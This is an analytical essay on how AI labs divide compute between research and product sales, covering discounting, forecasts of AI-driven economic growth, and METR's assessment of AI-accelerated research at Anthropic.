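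Selling first has less of an advantage if compute gets more expensive. At $40 million per megawatt, a year's sales from one megawatt buy only 1.25 megawatts, so research next year has to be worth at least 80 percent of research today for selling to be the better choice. Dylan Patel said SpaceX had been selling compute for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. He expected most contracts to stay below $20 million through the end of 2027, because data center builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow. At $20 million, a year's sales would buy 2.5 megawatts.

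Dwarkesh Patel found it odd that a lab could earn four times what its compute cost. If labs compete for a limited supply of chips, he expects the price to rise toward what the best lab can earn from them. As an early sign of this, he wrote in a July post that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the going rate for short rentals. If the price of compute rose to match revenue, a lab that used a megawatt for sales first would earn only enough to pay for one megawatt a year later.

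The ratio of 3.8 also overstates the benefit of selling when a lab already has many customers. If the last megawatt used for products earns half the average, the lab gives up only $25 million by using it for research instead. An extra megawatt of research will also add less next year if the lab is doing more research by then. With a = 0.5 and three times as much research compute, it would add 58 percent as much as it does now. The table shows how much research a lab gets next year for each megawatt-year of research it gives up now, with the last row adjusted to this year's value.

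| Assumption | Compute costs $13 million | Compute costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each product megawatt earns $50 million | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| The last megawatt earns $25 million | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| The last megawatt earns $25 million, and research compute triples | 1.1 | 0.36 |

In the last row, selling first is barely worthwhile even when compute is cheap. Newer chips would improve the result, since a megawatt of chips bought next year will do more computation than a megawatt running today, while partner fees would worsen it. The case for selling first is strong for a lab with few customers but weak for one that has already served its best-paying customers.

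All of this assumes that the lab can turn its money into chips. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to each have more than five gigawatts at the end of 2026. If revenue stayed at $50 million per megawatt and cost at $13 million, a lab that used all of its five gigawatts for products and spent all its revenue on more compute would have 19 gigawatts after one year and 74 after two. That is more than the roughly 70 gigawatts he expects the whole world to add in 2028. The lab would run out of chips to buy, or drive up their price, well before then.

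Anthropic may already have been in that position in mid-2026. Mowshowitz points out that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At $13 million per megawatt, that would pay for about ten gigawatts for a year, far more capacity than it had, so more sales would not have bought it much more research then. But it will need the sales later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

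In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a lab whose compute quadruples every year and which normally uses half of it to improve its models. If the lab starts this research a year late, it can follow the same path with only an eighth of its compute, but it reaches every milestone a year late. Reducing research causes a shorter delay than stopping it. In Gan's other paper, a lab that halves its research share finishes an 18-month path to expert-beating AI about four months late. Both scenarios rest on assumptions, including that research progress grows with the square root of compute.

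A lab that waits four months could lose its lead if a rival is three months behind. With no close rival, the delay costs the lab about four months' interest on whatever it expects to gain.

### Amodei's account of the split

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks labs have less choice than this suggests, as he explained in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. A lab that orders compute so far ahead can misjudge demand, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that overestimating it could bankrupt the company. Once the chips arrive, demand largely determines how they are split between research and sales. A lab that overestimated demand has spare chips for research but makes a loss, while one that underestimated it makes a profit but has fewer chips for research than it planned.

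Amodei used round numbers to show how a lab could spend heavily on research and still be profitable. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and the other half for training. Its profit is $50 billion. He stressed that these were not Anthropic's figures.

He thinks labs lose money because each model costs so much more to train than the last. A model might cost $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and bring in $4 billion. That is a $2 billion profit, but the lab is already spending $10 billion to train the next model. Labs should become profitable once training costs stop growing so fast. He does not expect competition to eliminate those profits, because only three or four companies can afford to take part and their models differ.

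Dwarkesh Patel objected that a lab expecting rapid progress should forgo the profit and put more than half its compute into research. Amodei answered that the returns to training are logarithmic, so each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement. Raising the training share from 50 to 70 percent gives a lab only 1.4 times as much training compute. In his example, that would cost another $20 billion, which the lab might do better to spend on serving customers or hiring engineers. If each dollar spent on serving customers still brought in three, sales would fall to $90 billion and the lab's $50 billion profit would become a $10 billion loss.

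If both uses have logarithmic returns, the formula in the two-use model becomes s/(1 − s) = V/A, so the split is even only if research and sales are worth the same. Research takes 67 percent of compute if it is worth twice as much as sales, and 91 percent if it is worth ten times as much. These shares are lower than with a = 0.5.

Another of Amodei's reasons for a mixed split is that a lab needs sales to raise money and sign contracts for next year's compute, but would soon have an outdated model and no customers if it trained nothing. He concluded that the research share would be somewhere between 10 and 90 percent, and used 50 only for illustration.

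Anthropic's results since then fit only part of his account. He had said the company could become profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. But research kept its large share of compute despite the shortage. Anthropic's leaders must have had more control over the split than he described.

### Epoch's rule for training and inference

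Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proposes a formula for dividing compute that does not mention superintelligence. The paper starts from the fact that a lab can often get equally good answers either by training a model for longer or by training one with less compute and using more each time someone runs it.

Suppose ten times as much training lets a lab use a tenth of the compute for inference without making the answers worse. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 for each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. When training and inference trade off in this proportion, an equal split always uses the least compute.

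The general rule covers exchanges that are not one for one. Suppose a lab must multiply training compute by 10^β to divide inference compute by 10^α. Starting from T units of training and I units of inference, a move of size t changes the total to

T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the split that uses the least total compute, a tiny shift toward training or inference doesn't reduce the total. This requires βT = αI, where T is training compute and I is inference compute, so training should take α/(α + β) of the total and inference β/(α + β). If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, then β is 1 and α is 2, and training should take two-thirds.

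*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) provides the measurements behind the rule. One method it studies is training a smaller language model on more text than usual. In its example, a hundredfold increase in training compute cut inference compute tenfold, which would put the training share at 33 percent. Another method is having a model write many solutions to a coding problem and picking the best. This took about 30 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training, which implies a training share of 60 percent. Epoch AI concludes that training and inference should use roughly the same amount of compute, unless a lab has used up the available trade-offs.

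In Epoch's rule, "training" means producing the model that customers use. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and $2 billion on inference in 2024, so training made up 20 percent of the two combined. The rule suggests that OpenAI could have saved money by training its models for longer, though it may have run out of ways to reduce inference spending through more training, or underestimated demand. The rule does not cover experiments and other research, which took most of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

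The rule only gives the cheapest way to provide answers of a given quality. It doesn't account for the value of a better model, so the recommended split stays the same even if revenue per megawatt doubles or the lab comes to believe that superintelligence is two years away.

A lab interested only in sales can be expected to train more as its business grows. If training and inference compute trade off one for one, a lab whose customers quadruple should double its training compute and halve the compute behind each answer. Its training and inference bills would both double, so the split between them would not change.

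## How does the size of the future economy affect the choice?

In the model with two uses of compute, the best research share rises as V, the lab's eventual gain from research, grows relative to sales. The simple argument for research is that V must be enormous because AI will make the economy many times larger. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. If a lab's AI did all that work and the lab kept 1 percent of the pay, it would take in $500 billion a year, compared with the yearly pace of $68 billion for Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. If the economy then grew tenfold, the same 1 percent would bring in $5 trillion a year, and giving up a few billion dollars of sales today would look like an easy decision.

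Economists disagree about whether AI would make the economy grow that much. Even if it did, a larger economy would not automatically make research more attractive to a lab.

### How fast the economy could grow

The US economy grows by about 2 percent a year and the world economy by about 3 percent. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30 percent in a year. They think AI is about as likely as not to automate most work and cause such growth by 2100. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can quickly add human workers, while anyone with money could add AI workers.

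More researchers produce more ideas, and more ideas raise output, but in rich countries higher output has not led to more people. If AI can do the research, higher output pays for more AI researchers, who produce more ideas. This cycle slows as the easy ideas run out and new ones get harder to find. Using estimates of how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth still accelerates if doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, raises output by about 60 percent or more.

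Cheap AI workers could make the economy grow very fast even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker that needs as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth would exceed 30 percent a year if the world invested at least 20 percent of its output, which is not an unusual share. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of estimates, the world would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. They expected falling chip prices to reduce the investment needed.

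Output could also make a one-time jump as AI takes over many tasks within a few years. If AI does 90 percent of all tasks almost for free and people move to the other 10 percent, output rises 100-fold under a moderate assumption about how much tasks depend on one another. If AI takes over only half of the tasks, output rises fourfold under the same assumption. These increases require practically unlimited AI labor, but in 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers.

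Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that spends part of its output on chips and on research that makes chips and software more efficient. Some of the compute trains AI that can do more tasks, and the rest runs digital workers, which raise output and so fund more AI. In the simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho, who present these results, think the simulation predicts growth that is too fast, since it has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. To slow it down, they assumed that investors are unsure how far automation will go, that displaced workers never find other jobs, and that developers keep only part of the gains. Growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. The simulation also assumes AI can replace people in physical work without robots, which makes its growth estimates too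 high, but it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which lowers them.

Critics reply that the work AI improves least limits overall growth. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20 percent of the US economy. If AI doubled their productivity, total output would rise by only 20 percent, because care, construction and hospitality would hardly change. This calculation assumes that AI does nothing for the other 80 percent, which would be wrong if robots learned to build houses.

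Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop the objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, using US data since 1950. They treat every task as essential, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit what the whole economy can produce. If AI continues the pattern of earlier automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. At a 10 percent discount rate, a dollar received in 2060 is worth about four cents today, so a lab would have much less reason to sacrifice sales on that schedule.

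The two camps agree that most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, and they differ mainly over how soon that will happen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output rises 100-fold when AI has taken over 90 percent of tasks and 10,000-fold at 99 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise says that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

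The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives reasons to expect it sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Their model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, but companies would aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Both criticisms are fair, though the post acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

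Most economists expect little change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, who gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for US growth was 3.5 percent a year up to 2050. They noted that electricity took decades to raise productivity and that power plants and data centers take years to build. Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't seem to explain why growth would stay so low for 20 years after robots could do most physical work. The survey also closed in February 2026, before the sharp rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads.

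Anthropic's economists have published scenarios for US output in 2030. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, output would be $34.1 trillion if AI has about the effect of the internet, and $44.4 trillion if AI does nearly all knowledge work and improves itself. Anthropic does not present either figure as a prediction.

| Estimate | Economy and date | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
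| Economists' median, Forecasting Research Institute | US, to 2050 | 2.5% |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | US, to 2050 | 3.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | US, 2075 | 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, as reported in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) | 2040 | 13% |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario, Financial Express | US, 2030 | 15% |
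| GATE with all three brakes, Potlogea and Ho | World, when AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% |
| GATE with default settings, Potlogea and Ho | World, when AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World, by 2100 | over 30%, with about even odds |

An economy that grows 2.5 percent a year will be 1.6 times as large after 20 years, and one that grows 15 percent a year will be 16 times as large.

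### What the prize is made of

The prize is the present value of what a lab expects to gain after the transition. A simple formula for it is

P × k × W / (1 + r)^T

Here W is the value, when the transition ends, of all income the new economy will produce from then on. The lab has a chance P of getting a share k of that income. The transition ends in T years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the lab marks down future income.

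Suppose a lab would keep 2 percent of the $50 trillion that workers earn today, or $1 trillion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, that income is worth $10 trillion on the day it starts, if it continues forever. If it starts ten years from now, it is worth $3.9 trillion today. If the lab has a one-in-four chance of getting it, its expected value today is just under $1 trillion.

The lab's decision depends on how much research changes this figure. More research can raise the lab's chance of success, bring the date forward or perhaps increase its share. If a lab were certain to receive $10 trillion on a fixed date whatever it did, it should ignore that money and sell as much as it could now. If another lab were competing for only $2 trillion, but more research raised its chance of success by ten percentage points, that research would be worth $200 billion.

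Reaching the prize sooner is valuable because the lab waits less time for the income. If the prize has a present value of $10 trillion and the discount rate is 10 percent, receiving all the income a year earlier raises that value by $1 trillion, to $11 trillion. Receiving it one month earlier adds about $80 billion, more than Anthropic sells in a year at its current pace.

In the example from the Dwarkesh Podcast, moving 2 of 20 gigawatts to research cost a lab about $107 billion in sales. For a $10 trillion prize, the move pays off if it brings the transition forward by about six weeks or raises the chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points. For a $1 trillion prize, it would have to bring the transition forward by about 13 months.

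A higher discount rate lowers the present value of the prize but raises the cost of waiting for it. The table shows both effects for a prize worth $10 trillion on the day it arrives.

| Discount rate | Value today if 3 years away | Gain from arriving a year sooner | Value today if 10 years away | Gain from arriving a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.6 trillion | $0.43 trillion | $6.1 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
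| 10% | $7.5 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
| 20% | $5.8 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $0.32 trillion |

Impatient investors would therefore pay more than patient ones to speed up the transition if they expected it in three years. If they expected it in ten, the discount rate would make little difference to the value of reaching it a year sooner.

### Why a larger economy may not mean a larger prize

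Expectations of faster growth raise the discount rate. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save, so they lend only at high interest rates. Those rates reduce the present value of the future income that growth increases.

*The Lucas Asset Pricing Model* (Carroll, 2023) explains a standard model of this effect. The model's only assets are fruit trees, and people eat the whole harvest each year. A tree therefore entitles its owner to a fixed share of the economy's output, much as a lab's stake in the future economy might.

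Suppose that output grows at a certain rate g. Let p stand for impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later. Let c measure how fast extra consumption loses value: when people consume 1 percent more, an extra dollar becomes c percent less valuable to them. To wait a year for their money, they need a return of p + cg. The tree's harvest grows by g anyway, so the harvest only has to provide the rest, p + (c − 1)g, as a yearly return on the price. A claim on a fixed share of output is therefore worth

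1/(p + (c − 1)g)

times the income it brings in now.

If c is 1, growth does not affect the value of the share. In an economy ten times as large, the share brings in ten times as many dollars, but each dollar is worth a tenth as much to people who are ten times as rich. If c is above 1, faster growth makes the share less valuable. The table gives the value of a share as a multiple of its current income when p is 2 percent.

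| Growth | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 | 50 | 25 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| 30% | no finite value | 50 | 3 |

The bottom row assumes that the economy grows by 30 percent a year forever. No economy can do that, so the row shows the direction of the effect and not a realistic price. Economists also disagree about c. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, cite the economist John Cochrane, who argues that in practice faster growth lowers share prices. That would put c above 1.

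If c is 1 and p is 2 percent, then under the formula people who expect 30 percent growth should discount future money at 32 percent. The simple argument makes it easy to project a lab's income from a booming economy but discount it at 10 percent, which would greatly overstate what that income is worth today. The lab might still be able to borrow at today's rates if its lenders did not expect a boom, which would make research cheap to fund.

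### The share a lab could keep

The asset-pricing result applies to a fixed share of world output, but a successful lab's share would probably rise. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic's sales are about 0.07 percent of that. If research raised a lab's sales from that level to 1 percent, they would be about 15 times as large even without economic growth. With c at 1 and p at 2 percent, a permanent 1 percent of world output would be worth $50 trillion, whether the economy grew by 3 percent a year or by 30. The simple argument is right that the prize could be huge, but more because of the jump in the lab's share than the size of the economy.

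A rising share is worth even more to investors who would otherwise lose from the transition. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, which makes their dividends 3.2 times as large. Under Chen's assumptions, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to the poorer investor. If such an advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI stocks in the model sell for roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and had AI agents produce most of the paper. The numbers illustrate the effect and are not a forecast.

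Competition could keep the lab's share of the gains small. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the value of AI models already goes to the people who use them. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns from Jane Street, he said. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a gigawatt of chips running fully capable AI could do the work of a million office workers earning $100,000 each, or $100 billion of work a year. Dylan Patel answered that a million extra software engineers would lower the cost of a software engineer. For the same reason, the $50 trillion that workers earn today is a poor guide to what labs could charge for doing all their work. If several labs offered equally good AI, its price would fall toward the cost of running it, and customers would keep most of the gain.

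If an AI boom needs as many complementary changes as the Industrial Revolution did, the companies that make them will also want a share of the gains. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

In the GATE simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about half of what the world's workers earn. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind the simulation, describes a single planner who makes all the decisions for everyone's benefit, which is one reason to be careful about applying the simulation's investment figures to labs. The planner has no rivals and counts gains to customers as its own, while a lab counts only what it can keep. Potlogea and Ho suggest that this difference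 may help explain why companies invest so much less, but they doubt it is the full explanation. When they assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, the planner's initial investment barely changed.

Governments or a company's own commitments could reduce the share further. Chow and colleagues think a state might well try to nationalize a company that developed such powerful AI, to spread the benefits more widely. They also mention windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to give away extraordinary profits, and the cap on investors' returns that OpenAI had at the time. If a lab thought it had an even chance of losing everything to the state, a $10 trillion payoff would be worth $5 trillion to it, and getting it a year sooner would be worth $500 billion.

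A tax affects the choice only if it treats the two uses of compute differently. If the government takes 25 percent of profits both now and after the transition, V and A fall by the same proportion and the best split does not change. A tax that took half of the gains after the transition would halve only V, which would shift the best split toward sales as much as doubling prices would.

Taxes of that kind may be more likely if the boom is large. Redistribution normally wastes some resources, which limits how much governments can redistribute. Chen argues that if AI made output explode, even very wasteful transfers would work because there would be much more to share. A lab that received 1 percent of the world's income while many people lost their jobs would also be an obvious target for such taxes. If the economy became ten times as large but the lab could keep only a tenth of its original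 share, it would end up with the same number of dollars.

### Motives other than profit

A lab's leaders may want influence more than consumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that the number of AI researchers the world can run would grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model takes about a tenth as much compute each year and the compute available for it grows 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5 percent a year. People would then have to decide quickly about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and who owns resources in space, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse. Whoever controlled superintelligence might be able to seize power.

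A leader may also have a reason to do research that isn't captured by the asset-pricing formula, which is to gain a say in such decisions or keep a rival from making them. Another billion dollars hardly changes how a very rich founder lives, but it can buy influence. How much influence it buys depends on what others have, so the lab's share still matters more than the size of the economy. Influence that arrives after the important decisions may be worth almost nothing, whereas income that arrives two years late loses only some of its value. Such a leader might therefore accept large losses in sales for a small increase in the chance of being first.

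Some people value the far future impartially, caring as much about someone born in 500 years as about someone alive now, so for them p is close to zero. If they would spend the money on helping others, c may also be low, because a fortune can help many people before an extra dollar does noticeably less good. The size of the future economy then counts almost in full, and the formula may give no finite value.

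The size of the future economy is a strong reason to care about the transition to superintelligence but a weak reason to hurry it. Suppose a good outcome would bring equal benefits every year for the next thousand years. Reaching it a year sooner would add at most one year of benefits, while raising its probability by one percentage point would add as much as ten years' worth. An impartial leader would therefore move compute to research mainly if the research made a good outcome more likely, and would accept a delay of several years for even a small improvement in the odds.

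## How much would more research compute speed up the transition?

If the prize is $10 trillion, a lab that moves 2 of its 20 gigawatts from customers to research for a year needs the transition to come about six weeks sooner to make up for the lost sales. Whether it gains those six weeks depends on what is limiting its research. More chips help at once if researchers are waiting for them, but if researchers are short of good ideas, the extra experiments will teach them little.

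AI research needs both labor and compute. People or AI systems think of ideas, write the code to test them and interpret the results, while compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines the two in a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

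Progress here means how fast a lab's software improves. Because the exponents add up to 1, a lab that quadruples both labor and compute progresses four times as fast. Quadrupling only labor makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling only compute makes it about 1.9 times as fast.

Labor is hard to measure when AI helps with some tasks much more than others. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests counting AI as a fourfold speedup of labor only if the company would be just as well off with no AI and a technical staff that did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's Mythos model had produced a speedup that large. Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produced, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain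 in productivity.

In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, published a note whose author guessed that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double a lab's overall pace. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same result, a speedup of 3.5^0.55, or 1.99 times. Both are informed guesses, so their agreement only mildly supports the exponents.

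### Why more labor calls for more compute

Suppose that a unit of progress is worth v to a lab and a unit of compute costs p. The lab should add compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs:

0.45 × v × (labor/compute)^0.55 = p

If v and p are fixed, only one ratio of labor to compute satisfies this equation, so a lab whose labor doubles should also double its research compute. Before the lab adds any chips, the doubling of labor makes the last unit of compute 46 percent more productive, because there are more good ideas to try per chip. The lab then adds chips until that productivity gain is gone.

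In practice, the price of compute changes, and short-term rents for chips rose by more than 40 percent between February and July 2026, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. If labor doubles while compute becomes 40 percent more expensive, the best amount of research compute rises by only about 8 percent. The sales a lab gives up by moving chips to research have also been rising.

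A lab that cannot get more chips can still change how it splits them. In the model with two uses of compute, if both uses have an exponent of 0.45, doubling research labor doubles the best ratio of research to product compute. Anthropic's split of 66 to 34 would become about 80 to 20. This assumes that better AI has no effect on sales, which is unrealistic for a company that sells the same AI it uses in research.

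Chips become even more useful when AI does most of the research, because they can then supply the labor too. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab with only AI researchers should use 55 percent of its research compute to run them and 45 percent for their experiments. Doubling that lab's research compute would double its progress, compared with a 37 percent increase for a lab with a fixed human staff. Anthropic was somewhere between these cases in August 2026. Claude led about a quarter of its research and collaborated with staff on about 90 percent of their work, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

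### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI has already sped up a lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. Between August 12 and October 29, it interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training runs, compute and unreleased models.

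METR tracked the models' scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

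This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher number by adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

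METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes some likely causes. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning. A lab can benefit from a new training method like this without using AI to do research.

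Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all research labor, Greenblatt's formula would predict nearly four times the old pace, about double what METR found. METR gave the polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

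Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, particularly for the share due to AI.

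The finding that progress has sped up is more certain, and it surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not what sped Anthropic up, but compute for experiments could still have grown faster. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to increase its research compute in proportion. Some of the progress METR credits to AI would then have come from the additional chips.

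The calculation divides METR's 80 percent using Greenblatt's exponents. If AI multiplied labor and Anthropic multiplied its research compute by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of the joint effect and compute for 45 percent.

| Source of the speed-up | Share | Multiplies the pace by |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, made more productive by AI | 44% | 1.36 |
| Additional research compute | 36% | 1.28 |
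| Everything else | 20% | 1.15 |

The three effects multiply to give a doubling. On this account, AI made labor only about 1.7 times as productive. The figure would have needed to be about 2.7 if higher labor productivity had produced all of the speedup credited to AI. Without the additional chips, Anthropic would have sped up about 1.6-fold instead of twofold.

Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough check of Tadepalli's account. The company's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Labs' compute has typically tripled each year, and the earlier pace of progress already depended on that growth, so only growth beyond it can help explain a speed-up. Fivefold growth is about 1.7 times threefold growth, which happens to be what Tadepalli's account needs. But the data are too rough to give the close match much weight.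 Chips cost more in 2026, so the quantity of compute grew less than the spending did, and some of the spending went to running Claude as a researcher, which the formula counts as labor.

Tadepalli's split also depends on the price of compute staying constant. If each doubling of research compute makes the next chip 40 percent more expensive, the lab adds fewer chips, and labor's share of the speed-up rises from 44 to 56 percent. For labor to account for 80 percent of the joint effect, the price of the next chip would have to rise about 2.4-fold with each doubling. So Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half is fragile, but it is hard to dispute that research compute contributed substantially.

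METR and Tadepalli may disagree less about what happened than about how to assign credit for it. If Anthropic added chips because Claude had made them more useful, AI also indirectly caused the progress that came from those chips. The distinction still matters to a lab dividing its compute, because if AI labor caused nearly all of the progress, the lab could speed up research while its chips keep serving customers. If Tadepalli is right, the lab has to move chips to research or buy more to get the full benefit of its own AI, which is also why Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research compute.

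### How far labor can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes a middling answer to the disputed question of how far careful thought can replace experiments. A researcher can get by with fewer experiments by designing them well or by testing an idea on a small model first. But the lab eventually has to test the idea at full size, however carefully the researcher has thought it through.

Economists measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is well above 1, the lab can substitute one for the other. If σ is zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, so extra labor achieves nothing without extra compute. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of 1.

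In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the past behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 when they measured research compute by the amount of calculation. Calculation became far cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and labs responded by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one.

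Their estimate was −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its biggest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The biggest models had grown faster than the price of computation had fallen, so a near-full-size experiment had become more expensive relative to a researcher. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

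The same spending pattern therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need calculations or big experiments. Which they need probably varies by project. A faster way to process data may work equally well in small and large models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few changes that help more as models get larger. Researchers running small experiments could easily miss or undervalue such changes.

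The data can't settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, headcounts that included sales and operations staff, and wages they partly reconstructed from job advertisements. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab had always used one-third as much for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's breakdown for that year suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs.

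The true ratio of research compute to training compute probably changed as labs grew. If it had stayed constant, using the wrong value would not distort the results. The estimate based on big experiments is affected most. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of big experiments never changes, and the estimate reflects how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices.

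In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that METR's findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views, because AI labor roughly doubled Anthropic's pace before any shortage of compute stopped it. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. But if research compute grew along with labor, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is very weak evidence about σ. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both inputs doubles progress whether labor and compute are perfect substitutes or each is useless without the other.

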